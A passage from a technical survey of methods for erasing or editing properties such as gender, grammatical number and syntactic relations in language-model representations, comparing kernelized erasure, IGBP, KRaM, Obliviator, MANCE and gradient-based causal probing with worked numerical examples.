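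The success of linear methods in these results depended on the label, so the results don't show that relations are more accessible to such methods than the agreement example suggests. Dai and colleagues labelled each place with its position in the grid, which is a property of one token. Jose and Berlin belong together if their indices match, and whether two variable numbers match is again a nonlinear function of both. A linear edit can move Berlin to another person's row, but a linear eraser trained on pairs labelled "bound" and "not bound" could still find nothing to remove.

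## Removing nonlinearly encoded information

After linear erasure, a small neural network can sometimes still recover the erased property easily. Several methods are designed to remove this remaining information too. Researchers mostly developed them to hide sensitive attributes, such as the gender of the person a text describes, so they trained new classifiers, called adversaries, on the edited vectors and measured how well these recovered the attribute.

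### Erasing in a richer feature space

A linear classifier can detect agreement between a noun and a verb if it receives the product of their numbers as an extra input. Kernel methods supply such inputs. A kernel is a similarity measure κ(x, y) that equals the dot product Φ(x)ᵀΦ(y), where Φ maps each vector to a longer list of features. For vectors with two entries, the polynomial kernel (xᵀy + 1)² corresponds to six features:

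Φ(x) = (1, √2x₁, √2x₂, x₁², x₂², √2x₁x₂)

Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, used this idea to extend RLACE to nonlinear encodings.

1. Map every representation into the feature space. Some kernels have infinitely many features, so the method approximates them with 1,024.
2. Run RLACE on the features to find one direction, and delete it.
3. Train a neural network that turns each original vector x into a new vector x′ of the same length, whose features match the edited ones as closely as possible.

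The third step is difficult because the edited features usually don't belong to any ordinary vector. Take the four noun-verb pairs at (±1, ±1). Agreeing and disagreeing pairs differ on average only in the last feature, so the second step sets it to zero. For "boy locks", at (1, 1), the third step then needs a vector whose entries are both 1 but whose product is 0. No such vector exists, so the network has to compromise. It minimizes

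‖PΦ(x) − Φ(x′)‖² + ‖(I − P)Φ(x′)‖²

where P is the projection from the second step. For (1, 1), the minimum is at about (0.69, 0.69). The other three pairs shrink by the same factor and keep their signs, so agreement remains perfectly readable.

The method did better on gender. Ravfogel and colleagues tested it on GloVe vectors, which represent each word by one fixed vector, with labels for whether a word leans male or female. Guessing gives about 50% accuracy on this task. Before the edits, adversaries with every kernel predicted the label with over 99% accuracy. After erasure, adversaries with the same kernel and settings as those used for erasure averaged 59% for polynomial kernels, 69% for Gaussian kernels and 75% for Laplace kernels.

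Other adversaries could still recover gender, whichever kernel was used for erasure. A polynomial kernel with different settings recovered it with 98% accuracy, and a neural network with one hidden layer did so with 97%. Both accuracies were the same after erasure with a linear kernel, so the richer features gave no added protection against these adversaries. Mixing several kernels did not help either.

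The edits did little damage to other information. The correlation between the GloVe vectors' similarities and human similarity ratings was 0.400 before the edits and at least 0.387 after them. With BERT's vectors for short biographies, accuracy at predicting profession fell from 76.9% to 74.2%. But the small loss on GloVe is less impressive because much of the gender information survived.

### Why protection does not transfer

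A kernel's features depend on its type and settings. Suppose a vector contains three independent signs a, b and c, and the property is their product abc. Every feature of a degree-2 polynomial kernel has the same average for both values of the property, so the method deletes nothing. Yet a classifier with a degree-3 kernel can predict the property perfectly. Erasing with a higher-degree kernel has the same problem when the property is a product of more signs than the kernel's degree.

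A Gaussian kernel covers products of every degree. Erasure with this kernel would in principle protect against every adversary if each set of edited features belonged to an ordinary vector. As the agreement example shows, such a vector may not exist, and approximating the kernel with 1,024 features introduces further error. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) adds that linear erasure in a feature space stops only adversaries that are linear in that space, so a nonlinear adversary can still exploit patterns among the edited features.

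To hide a property from every adversary, an edit must make the representation statistically independent of that property. For subject number, the edited vectors for singular and plural subjects must have the same distribution, whereas linear guardedness only requires the two groups to have the same mean.

Replacing every representation with a vector of zeros achieves independence, but it also destroys all other information. Random vectors have the same effect, as Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*. Achieving independence while keeping the other information is harder. A formula like LEACE's can equalize the means by deleting a few directions, but equalizing whole distributions generally takes a nonlinear edit, which researchers have to search for with no guarantee of success.

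Checking that the removal worked is also difficult. In a sample of 10,000 different vectors, some sufficiently complicated function will separate the two groups even if the property is independent of the representation. Akbari and colleagues therefore consider only smooth functions. Any test on a finite sample needs a restriction of this kind, so an adversary's failure to predict the property is evidence of independence but doesn't prove it.

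Finally, making the vectors independent of a property also removes information that correlates with it. If most nurses in a dataset are women, a vector that identifies nurses also carries information about gender. Once gender is completely erased, any classifier that predicts profession from the vectors must predict "nurse" at the same rate for men and women, so some of its predictions will be wrong.

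### Projecting onto a neural network's boundary

Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, proposed iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP), which replaces INLP's linear classifiers with small neural networks. Let f(x) be the network's score for a representation x, positive for one value of the property and negative for the other. Each round trains a new network and then moves every representation to

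x′ = x − f(x)∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖²

The gradient ∇f(x) is the direction in which the score rises fastest. If the network were linear near x, this step would land exactly on its decision boundary, where f is zero and the output favors neither value. With a linear classifier, the formula reduces to INLP's projection. With a neural network, the direction varies from vector to vector, so IGBP doesn't need to delete any direction from the whole dataset.

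IGBP removed much more gender information than earlier methods. With GloVe vectors, an adversary with a Gaussian kernel predicted gender with 69.9% accuracy after IGBP, compared with 94.4% after INLP and 96.2% after kernelized erasure. With BERT's vectors for biographies, IGBP lowered the accuracy of a neural network with two hidden layers from 99.3% to 69.7%, while accuracy on profession fell only from 79.9% to 78.8%. A good deal of gender information therefore remained, even though IGBP targets nonlinear encodings. Iskander and colleagues also tried larger networks for the erasure, but these reduced bias in the profession classifier only slightly further.

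### Spreading each group over the whole space

Kernelized rate-distortion maximization (KRaM), the method of Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, trains a neural network to map each representation to a new one. It relies on the rate-distortion function R(Z), which is roughly the number of bits needed to store a set of vectors Z to a given precision. R(Z) grows as the vectors spread out. The network maximizes

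R(Z | K) − λ|R(Z) − b|

For a property such as gender, R(Z | K) measures how widely vectors with the same label are spread. The constant b is the value of R for the original vectors, and λ sets the weight of the second term. Maximizing the first term pushes vectors with the same label apart. The second term keeps the overall volume roughly constant, so the groups have to overlap. Without the second term, the overall volume would grow too, and the groups could expand and remain separable.

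After KRaM edited GloVe vectors, a neural network's accuracy at predicting gender from them fell from 100% to 52.6%, close to chance. The edit also did a lot of damage to the vectors. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found that only 65% of each vector's neighbours, defined as the nearest half of the dataset, stayed the same, compared with 50% for random vectors. The vectors' score on a word-similarity benchmark fell from 0.70 to 0.48. The researchers regard the minimum damage needed for complete erasure as an open question.

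In the same experiment, kernelized erasure had a leakage of 63.5%, far below the 96% to 97% in the two earlier papers. This is possibly because this version of kernelized erasure returned vectors that spanned only 100 of the original 300 dimensions, and so had already lost a lot of other information. How much information an eraser appears to leave depends heavily on how researchers configure it and which adversary they use.

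### Minimizing dependence directly

Akbari and colleagues try to make the representation independent of the property by minimizing the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). This criterion maps both the representations and the labels into kernel feature spaces and adds up the squared covariances between their features. For suitable kernels, including the Gaussian, HSIC is zero exactly when the two are independent. For n examples, its estimate is

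HSIC ≈ (1/n²) tr(KHLH)

where K contains the kernel similarities between the representations, L contains those between the labels, H subtracts the averages, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The Obliviator method alternates between two steps. It first trains a network to lower the HSIC between the network's output and the property while keeping the output dependent on the original vectors and, if available, on task labels. It then looks for functions of the output that have no covariance with the property but retain as much other information as possible, and passes their values to the next round. Unlike kernelized erasure, Obliviator computes kernel features from the edited vectors, so it doesn't have to find ordinary vectors that match edited features.

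After erasure with Obliviator, the best of several nonlinear adversaries predicted gender and race with close to chance accuracy. After erasure with the best earlier method, adversary accuracy was still 12 to 14 points above chance on BERT vectors fine-tuned for the task, and 8 to 12 points above chance on frozen BERT vectors without task labels. Obliviator reduced task accuracy more on the frozen vectors than on the fine-tuned ones.

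The damage was smaller with vectors from DeepSeek-LLM-7B, a larger language model, when task labels were available. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the damage from erasure reflects what a particular model has learned and not necessarily a link in the real world. This may explain the difference between models, but some damage is unavoidable with any model if gender and profession are correlated in the data.

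### Keeping edits near natural representations

The most recent of these methods comes from Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*. They assume that the representations a model computes from natural inputs lie close to a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. They hypothesize that an edit along this surface does less damage to other information than an equally effective edit that leaves it. MANCE applies this idea in repeated rounds:

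1. Train a neural probe for the property, and compute the gradient of its score at each representation.
2. Find the nearest unedited representations, and keep the main directions in which they vary.
3. Project the gradient onto these directions, giving more weight to those with more variation.
4. Remove some of the representation's component along the resulting direction, moving it by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours.

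The method runs for 60 rounds and retrains the probe every eight rounds. A variant called MANCE++ first applies LEACE, which equalizes the class means, and then deletes the two directions in which the variances of the two classes differ most.

The tests covered 119 settings, 80 with image representations and 39 with text. The text settings tested three properties in each of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. The properties were gender in biographies, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and safety. For each property, Avitan and colleagues chose a second one to preserve, such as profession in the case of gender, and considered only edits that reduced a probe's accuracy on the second property by no more than a fixed amount.

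The table shows the text results under two such limits. "Leakage" is how many percentage points higher a new neural probe scored than a baseline that always gives the most common answer. "At chance" shows how many of the settings where the method stayed within the limit had a probe score within half a point of that baseline.

| Method | Leakage, limit of 1 point | At chance | Leakage, limit of 5 points | At chance |
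|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5 of 38 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 7 of 38 | 13.7 | 8 of 39 |
| IGBP | 9.5 | 4 of 37 | 9.4 | 4 of 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 13 of 39 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ without the manifold constraint | 5.7 | 7 of 20 | 10.0 | 11 of 32 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 19 of 33 | 0.0 | 34 of 38 |

These results are strong, but the protocol favours low leakage figures. For each iterative method, Avitan and colleagues reported the round with the lowest leakage on the test data. They also measured leakage with a smaller probe, trained for fewer steps, than the one that guided MANCE (128 hidden units and 200 steps, compared with 512 units and 800 steps). A stronger probe might recover more information. The comparison with Obliviator is also uncertain, because another table in the paper shows Obliviator within the 1-point limit in only 13 of the 39 settings.

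The evidence for the manifold hypothesis comes mainly from the version without the constraint, which leaked more and exceeded the limits more often. But this version also dropped the cap on how far each vector could move and used one step size for all vectors. The constrained version's better results may therefore come partly from smaller, better-adjusted steps.

### Hiding a property and testing its use

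Hiding a property and testing whether a model uses it are different goals. To hide gender, an eraser must edit the vectors so that no classifier trained on them can recover it. In causal probing, the edited vectors go back into a frozen model, whose later layers cannot adapt to them.

An edit can therefore succeed at one goal and fail at the other. Suppose an experimenter shuffles the 768 entries of every BERT vector in the same way. This hides nothing, because a new classifier could still recover every property, but BERT's later layers would probably produce nonsense. Reversing the component for subject number could make BERT predict the wrong verb form, but a new classifier would learn the reversed code.

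For causal probing, complete erasure would be most useful for interpreting null results. If an edited vector is independent of subject number, no later layer, however nonlinear, can recover number from that vector. Unchanged behaviour would then mean that the model didn't need number from that position, though it might still get number from another token. If performance drops, the experimenter also needs to know that the model could still read everything else in the vector. A newly trained probe can't establish this, because it may read information that the model can't.

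None of these five papers put its edited vectors back into a frozen language model and measured the model's predictions. Iskander and colleagues mention causal interventions only as a possible future use. Small neural networks could still recover gender almost perfectly after kernelized erasure. This finding is the most relevant to causal probing because a language model's own nonlinear layers might recover gender too.

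The methods also differ in how well a frozen model could use their output. Avitan and colleagues note that Obliviator's output may have a different number of entries from the original, in which case it cannot go back into the model. KRaM's objective depends only on dot products between the new vectors, so rotating all of them together would not change its value, and nothing in it keeps a property in the directions that later layers use. IGBP and MANCE edit vectors in the original space. MANCE is the most promising candidate because it takes small steps near natural representations, but this has yet to be tested.

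### Erasing a relation

None of the five papers erased a relation between words. They targeted attributes of a single person, text or image, or measurements such as a district's demographic makeup. The closest case was information about which of two responses a person judged more helpful, but this was a control in the MANCE experiments, meant to be preserved.

The four noun-verb pairs give some idea of what might happen if IGBP trains a probe whose score is the product of the two entries. One round moves (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.5) and (1, −1) to (0.5, −0.5). All four pairs keep their signs, so a new probe can still detect agreement, and the next round halves the vectors again. Agreement becomes undetectable only when the vectors are so small that noise or rounding hides it, and by then the grammatical number of both words is lost too.

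MANCE++ removes more than agreement. Its preliminary step can detect agreement, which LEACE misses, because the two entries vary together in agreeing pairs and in opposite directions in disagreeing ones. The variances of the two groups differ most along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Deleting both directions moves every pair to (0, 0), which removes agreement but also both words' grammatical number. Deleting only the verb's number would hide agreement just as completely while keeping the noun's.

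## Editing a representation with a probe's gradient

A trained probe can also guide an edit to the representation of a single input. The experimenter freezes the probe, calculates how a small change in each entry of the representation would affect its output, and adjusts the entries until the probe predicts a different value. The experimenter then puts the edited vector back into the model. IGBP and MANCE use similar calculations to hide a property across a whole dataset, whereas a gradient-based intervention is meant to change the property's value for one input, such as from "singular" to "plural".

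Let g be the probe, h the representation, z′ the wanted value and L the probe's loss. One step of the edit is

h ← h − η ∇L(g(h), z′)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to h and η sets the size of the step. Training a probe involves the same kind of calculation, except that training adjusts the probe's weights and leaves h alone.

If a linear probe assigns "plural" the probability p = σ(w·h + b), the gradient of its cross-entropy loss with respect to h is (p − z′)w, where the target z′ is 1 for plural and 0 for singular. Every step therefore moves h along w, much as AlterRep does with a single direction. A nonlinear probe's gradient can point in a different direction at each h. When the probe's input joins the vectors of two words, the change to one vector can depend on the other, as an edit to agreement requires.

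### Correcting a recurrent network

The earliest of these experiments corrected errors in subject-verb agreement. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a language model that reads one word at a time and carries information forward in two vectors, a hidden state and a memory cell. They trained classifiers to predict from these vectors whether the verb should be singular or plural. In sentences where the network later assigned the wrong verb form a higher probability, the classifiers were less accurate at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared.

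The researchers paused the network right after the subject. Four classifiers, one for the hidden state and one for the memory cell in each of the two layers, predicted the verb's number. The researchers moved each vector towards the correct number with a small gradient step (η = 0.5), then let the network process the rest of the sentence without further edits.

With the edit, the network preferred the right verb form in 85.4% of 41 test sentences, up from 78.1%, and in 75.6% of 369 nonsense variants, up from 70.7%. These are gains of 3 and 18 sentences. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", the network slightly preferred "suggest" before the edit and clearly preferred "suggests" after it, while the scores of the earlier words hardly changed. The effect lasted to later words, where classifiers read the correct number more accurately, even from parts of the network that the researchers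 had not edited.

Unintended damage to the representation could explain why an edit harms predictions, but it does not easily explain why an edit improves them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the network uses the information the classifiers found, although the test set was small. However, the edit changed only the stored number of one noun, not which noun was the subject.

### Rewriting a parse tree

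In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) applied gradient edits to a relation, the syntactic distance between words. They used sentences with two possible readings, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog MASK falling". The masked verb must be singular if "the dog" begins a new clause, and plural if the boy and the dog were both falling. Each reading has its own parse tree, so the researchers could edit BERT's vectors to fit either tree and predict which verbs should become more likely.

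They compared four probes. Two were Hewitt and Manning's linear probes for distance and depth, and the others were nonlinear distance probes with two and three layers. For the linear distance probe, d(u, v) = ‖B(h_u − h_v)‖², and the gradient of the distance with respect to h_u is

2BᵀB(h_u − h_v)

The gradient with respect to h_v is the negative of this. An edit therefore pushes two words' vectors apart or pulls them together, in a direction that depends on both. Because the target is a complete tree, the descent adjusts all the words' vectors jointly.

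Tucker and colleagues set no limit on how far the vectors could move. Gradient descent stopped only after 5,000 consecutive updates failed to reduce the probe's loss.

In the larger BERT model, edits with the three-layer distance probe had the expected effect. In layers 4 to 21 of 24, plural verbs were significantly more likely after edits towards the plural tree than after edits towards the singular tree. The second test used 60 sentences such as "When the dog scratched the vet MASK ran", where the missing word can be an adverb ("immediately") or a noun ("she"). Edits towards the two trees led to significantly different predictions in layers 5 to 19.

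Nonlinear distance probes worked better than the linear one. The depth probe had little effect, although it could read depth well.

These results suggest that BERT uses something like syntactic distance, but the edits may instead have worked by changing the encoded number. In ordinary text, the shape of the tree is correlated with the number of the verb, so a probe may use plural number to predict the plural tree. Gradient descent could then lower the probe's loss by encoding plural number in the vector at MASK. The AlterRep experiments guarded against a similar problem by training on past-tense verbs, but this study had no such control. The adverb sentences don't depend on number, but the same concern applies to part of speech.

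Tucker and colleagues also checked that the probe decoded the intended trees from the edited vectors. This is weak evidence, because gradient descent had optimized the vectors for that result.

They found no consistent effect in a second BERT model, fine-tuned to answer questions. In one test, the model had to say who was desperate in "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge". Its answer depended more on which layer the researchers edited than on which tree they chose. They concluded that this model may not use syntax, but acknowledged that the experiment could not prove it.

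### Second copies and dropout probes

Such a null result can occur even if the model uses the property and the probe reads it perfectly. Suppose a representation stores grammatical number twice, as (x, x), and later layers read only the first entry. A probe that reads only the second entry is always right. But its gradient with respect to the first entry is zero, so the edit turns (1, 1) into (1, −1) and the model's predictions stay the same.

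Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, looked for this kind of redundancy in the smaller BERT model. They split its layer-4 vectors into halves and estimated how much information each half and the whole vector contained about a word's depth in the parse tree. The estimates were 2.2 nats for the first half, 2.6 for the second and 2.7 for the whole vector (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For a question-answering version of the model, the corresponding estimates were 2.7, 2.8 and 2.8. Each half therefore seems to contain most of the information. The estimates are lower bounds, so they may understate what the whole vector adds.

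Their remedy, the dropout probe, is trained with a random share of its inputs set to zero in each batch, so it cannot rely on one copy and learns to use all of them. The experimenter then switches dropout off and follows the gradient as before. In the example, the probe would learn to use the sum of both entries, and the edit would turn (1, 1) into (−1, −1).

Dropout changed two of the earlier null results. In masked BERT, edits with a depth probe affected the choice between singular and plural verbs. In the question-answering model, edits shifted the answers to questions such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" toward those implied by the new tree. The effects were smaller for two other kinds of ambiguity, but depth probes had larger effects with dropout than without it for all three kinds.

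Besides the change in dropout, the 2022 experiment used a smaller question-answering model than the 2021 one, and the researchers trained the probes for up to 100 passes over the data instead of 30. Even without dropout, the distance probe now had a small effect, which shrank when they went back to 30 passes.

Dropout also made the probes less accurate at predicting parse trees, but edits made using them had larger effects. The most accurate probe is therefore not necessarily the best one for causal probing.

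Tucker and colleagues wrote 288 questions such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?" Here "was" shows that the cabinet was green, while "were" would mean that the keys were. Editing layer 4 to fit the correct tree improved the model's answers, as some edits did in the LSTM experiment, and probes with more dropout usually helped more. With the most dropout and the longest gradient descent, however, performance got worse again, possibly because the vectors no longer resembled natural ones.

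The same method had no effect on two natural language inference models. In one test, both answered "entailment" to every prompt, and no edit moved more than 1% of the probability. Redundancy is a less likely explanation here because the probes used dropout. A model may also assign so much probability to one answer that no edit of this size can change its output.

The size of an effect also depended on when the descent stopped. Running it until the probe's loss was lower typically changed the model's output more. A large effect may therefore reflect a strong edit as well as a model that relies heavily on syntax.

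### Bounded steps

Adversarial attacks offer a way to limit the edit. An attack makes a small change to a classifier's input so that the classifier gives a wrong answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient once and moves every entry of the input by the same amount, ε, up or down depending on the sign of the gradient for that entry. FGSM made one image classifier mislabel 89.4% of the altered images.

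An untargeted attack raises the loss for the true value z, while a targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen value z′. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives both formulas. Applied to a representation h and a probe g, they are

h′ = h + ε sign(∇L(g(h), z)) (untargeted)

h′ = h − ε sign(∇L(g(h), z′)) (targeted)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If an entry has moved more than ε from its original value, PGD moves it back to that limit. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change, and that an iterative version gave better results.

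Davies and colleagues used both attacks to edit BERT's representations. Their paper describes a targeted FGSM step but prints it with a plus sign. As printed, the step would make the probe less likely to predict the target value.

The plus sign may be left over from the 2023 version of the paper, which described untargeted attacks. For a property with two values, raising the loss for the old value and lowering it for the new one give the same FGSM step, so the experiments may have been correct even though the formula is wrong.

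A limit on each entry can still allow a large edit overall. With ε = 0.1, FGSM can move a vector with 768 entries by a distance of 0.1 × √768, or about 2.8. If the probe is linear, FGSM changes its score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so small changes to many entries can add up to a large change in the score. This helps explain why attacks on images can fool a classifier without changing what the picture shows. In causal probing, an edit might similarly fool the probe without changing the property that the model uses.

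### Gradient steps on agreement

The agreement example shows when such an edit works. The vector is (a, b), where a and b are the grammatical numbers of the noun and the verb, and the words agree when ab is positive. If a probe has learned to use ab as its score, the gradient of the score is (b, a). When both words are singular, both entries are positive, so a targeted FGSM step towards "disagree" subtracts ε from each entry of the vector.

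| Start | ε | After one FGSM step | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.7 | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.09 |
| (1, 1) | 1.0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1.2 | (−0.2, −0.2) | 0.04 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.1 | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.36 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.7 | (0.3, −0.2) | −0.06 |
| (1, 0.5) | 1.2 | (−0.2, −0.7) | 0.14 |

From (1, 1), equal steps in both entries can bring the product to zero but never make it negative. Changing the sign of just one entry would flip agreement, but the gradient is the same for both. From (1, 0.5), a step of 0.7 changes the sign of the verb's number and not the noun's, so agreement flips. A step smaller than 0.5 would change neither sign, and one larger than 1 would change both. In general, one FGSM step flips agreement only if ε lies between the absolute values of the two entries.

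PGD does better from (1, 0.5). With ε = 0.7 and steps of 0.07, it first lowers both entries. Once b is negative, the gradient for a changes sign, so PGD raises a again. After 26 steps it reaches (1.7, −0.2), where the product is −0.34. The edit flips agreement but also makes the noun's number much stronger. From (1, 1), PGD still moves both entries equally, so it stays on the diagonal.

Ordinary gradient descent has the same difficulty. With very small steps, a² − b² stays constant while the product falls. Starting from (1, 0.5), the product reaches zero at about (0.87, 0), so the noun keeps most of its number information. From (1, 0.9), it reaches zero at about (0.44, 0), and from (1, 1), it reaches zero only at (0, 0). In real vectors, a and b are rarely exactly equal in size, so descent will usually get past zero eventually. But when two words encode number about equally strongly, descent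 can first erase much of the number information in both.

These calculations assume that the probe has learned the exact product, but a probe can classify all four original pairs correctly without learning it. For example, the score |a + b| − 1 equals ab at all four points. A step of 0.7 from (1, 1) leads to (0.3, 0.3), where this score is −0.4 and the probe classifies the words as disagreeing. Yet both words are still singular, and a model that computes the product would still treat them as agreeing. The edit would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, even if the model relies on agreement for every prediction.

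Gradient edits can therefore work in a case where LEACE cannot change the representation at all, but their success depends on the starting vector, the step size and how the probe behaves on vectors unlike its training data.

### CALM and its 14 relations

Davies and colleagues applied gradient edits to a much wider set of relations. Their framework, Competence-based Analysis of Language Models (CALM), uses fill-in prompts for 14 relations from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. Besides "is a kind of", the relations include "is part of", "is made of", "is used for" and "causes the desire to". They ran the experiments on the smaller BERT model and a RoBERTa model of similar size.

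Each relation has its own probe, which has two hidden layers and is trained to predict whether a pair of last-layer vectors is a match. In the prompt "A laser is a MASK which creates coherent light", for example, the first vector is the one at MASK. The second comes from running the model again with a word in place of MASK. That word is the correct answer, "device", in positive examples and the answer to another prompt in negative ones.

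The researchers then edited the joined pair with FGSM or PGD, using ε = 0.1 and, for PGD, 40 steps of 0.01. They put only the MASK half of the edited pair back into the model and recorded the new predictions. Editing the last layer prevents the model from recovering the information from other tokens, but it does not show how earlier layers used the relation.

Keeping only half of the edit also weakens the link between the probe and the intervention. In the agreement example, FGSM moves (1, 0.5) to (0.3, −0.2), which flips agreement, but keeping only the change to the first entry gives (0.3, 0.5), which doesn't. The same could happen with CALM's edits, because the probe classified the complete pair.

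The pair is unusual for a relational probe because both vectors come from the position of the missing word, and neither comes from "laser". The vector at MASK contains the model's guess, so a probe could score well by checking whether that guess matches the second word. This check would be much the same for all 14 relations, and an edit based on it could change the prediction without targeting any particular relation.

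A probe might not even use the vector at MASK. If the wrong answer "fruit" replaces "device", the vector for "fruit" alone may be enough to tell that the word doesn't fit the sentence. The probe's gradient for the MASK half could then be tiny, but FGSM discards the size of the gradient and still moves each entry by 0.1. This would change the MASK vector substantially in a direction that has little to do with the relation.

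Davies and Khakzar acknowledge that with interventions like CALM's and Tucker and colleagues', it is difficult to tell whether a model's behavior changes because the model uses the target property or because the edit damaged other information. Canby and colleagues later measured how completely and how selectively such edits change a property.

### What the competence score measures

CALM summarizes its results in a competence score. For a hypernymy prompt, an ideal model should change its predictions when an edit targets hypernymy and keep them when an edit targets any of the other 13 relations. Let c be the relation that the prompt asks for, and let o_j be the share of predictions that stay the same after the edit for relation j. In simplified notation, the score is

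C = [(1 − o_c) + Σ o_j] / 14

where the sum runs over the other 13 relations. The score compares predictions before and after the edit without checking whether they are correct. It also assumes that the relations are independent, which Davies and colleagues admit is not strictly true, since knowing that something has leaves makes it more likely to be a plant.

BERT scored 0.381 and RoBERTa 0.334, compared with 0.071 for chance. An edit that changes nothing would score 13/14, or about 0.93, because every o would be 1. (This is arithmetic from the formula, not a result in the paper.) An edit that changes every prediction would score 1/14, or 0.071, the same as chance. The target relation can therefore contribute at most 0.071 to the score, and the rest depends on how little the other edits change the predictions.

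A similar calculation shows that edits with no selectivity could produce the reported scores. If an edit leaves the same share o of predictions unchanged whichever relation it targets, the score is (1 + 12o)/14. BERT's score of 0.381 would result if that share were 36%, and RoBERTa's score would result if it were 31%. The score therefore depends on both the model's competence and the strength of the edit.

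The researchers chose that strength partly based on how it affected predictions. At ε = 0.3, even random changes did considerable damage, and below 0.1, predictions changed for only a few test prompts. Weaker edits would generally score higher under the formula.

Across the 14 relations, competence and accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.508 (p = 0.064). The correlation is positive, as expected, but it misses the usual threshold of p < 0.05, and 14 relations is a small sample. Confidence could also explain the correlation. If a model is more confident on the relations where it is more accurate, an edit of a given size will change fewer of its predictions there, which raises the competence score even if the edit has nothing to do with the relation.

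The 2023 version of the paper allows a better test of whether the edits were specific. It reports how much each relation's edit reduced accuracy on every relation's prompts, and it adds a second set of hypernymy prompts, for 15 tasks in all. If the edits were specific, each task's own edit should reduce accuracy on that task more than the average edit does. By a count of the paper's averages, this was true of 11 of the 15 tasks in BERT but only 7 in RoBERTa. On the original hypernymy prompts, BERT lost 1.7% of its accuracy after the hypernymy edit, no more than after the average edit. So there is some evidence that the edits were specific in BERT, but little in RoBERTa.

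### In what sense CALM was first

In 2021, Tucker and colleagues used a nonlinear probe to edit a relation, syntactic distance. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that work but point out that it did not limit the size of its edits, and they present their own approach as the first to target arbitrarily encoded relational properties. Given the earlier work, it is more reasonable to say that CALM extended gradient edits from syntax to lexical and commonsense relations, and brought to the causal probing of language models standard adversarial attacks, which put a fixed limit on the change to each entry of the representation.

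Davies and colleagues adapted the idea of bounded attacks on internal representations from Kos and colleagues, who had used FGSM and PGD in 2018 to edit the internal vectors of an image-generating network.

The phrase "arbitrarily encoded" also needs qualifying. The method accepts any probe with a gradient, but CALM's probes all had the same design. The gradient calculation also shows that even if a probe classifies every training pair correctly, its edit may leave the relation intact.

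INLP can run on the joined vectors of several words, contrary to the 2023 version's added claim that linear methods like it cannot edit a property spread across words. It finds nothing to remove in the agreement example, but some of the 14 relations may be easier for it to detect.

Davies and colleagues did not run any linear method on these tasks. They recommend INLP for properties known to be linearly encoded, and suggest comparing gradient edits based on linear and nonlinear probes. Without that comparison, CALM's results cannot show that any of the 14 relations is nonlinearly encoded, or that a nonlinear edit affects information a linear edit would miss.

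## Whether an intervention changed the right property and only that one

Linear erasure and gradient edits both depend on a probe to find the property in the representation. The probe may rely partly on other features that help predict the property because they tend to accompany it in the training data, and an edit based on the probe will then change those features too.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) that this problem is hard to avoid. They constructed a setting as favourable as possible for a probe to learn only the property's own features. The trained probe still gave some weight to other features, which limits any interpretation method that relies on the probe.

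### A probe that also reads the wrong noun

We can see how this happens with a vector of two numbers, (s, d). Let s be +1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one. Let d encode number in the same way for a distractor, a noun such as "keys" that stands between the subject and the verb. Each noun is singular in half of the sentences, and s = d in 70% of them.

The first entry alone predicts subject number perfectly. But if a logistic probe starts with zero weights, its first training step gives the two entries weights in the ratio 1 to 0.4, because the distractor's number correlates with the subject's. This probe classifies every sentence correctly, so its accuracy gives no hint that it uses the distractor. (In this example, much longer training would shrink the distractor's relative weight.)

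Mean projection finds the same direction, because the vectors average (1, 0.4) for singular subjects and (−1, −0.4) for plural subjects. The table shows the effect of deleting that direction.

| Subject | Distractor | Share of sentences | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Singular | 35% | (1, 1) | (−0.21, 0.52) |
| Singular | Plural | 15% | (1, −1) | (0.48, −1.21) |
| Plural | Singular | 15% | (−1, 1) | (−0.48, 1.21) |
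| Plural | Plural | 35% | (−1, −1) | (0.21, −0.52) |

Subject number is now linearly guarded, but the first entry isn't zero. A frozen model that chooses the verb by the sign of this entry would get the verb wrong in the 70% of sentences where the nouns match and right in the other 30%. The edit also shrank the distractor's entry in some sentences and enlarged it in others. Even a model that relied only on the distractor could therefore change its predictions, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the model uses subject number.

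A better edit for causal probing would set the first entry to zero and leave the second unchanged, but it wouldn't achieve linear guardedness, because a new classifier trained on the vectors (0, d) could predict subject number from the distractor with 70% accuracy. LEACE and mean projection must therefore alter the distractor's entry whenever subject number and distractor number correlate in the data. Fitting them to sentences in which the nouns match in number half the time solves the problem here, but experimenters can balance the data only for correlated properties they have thought of.

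### Validation probes

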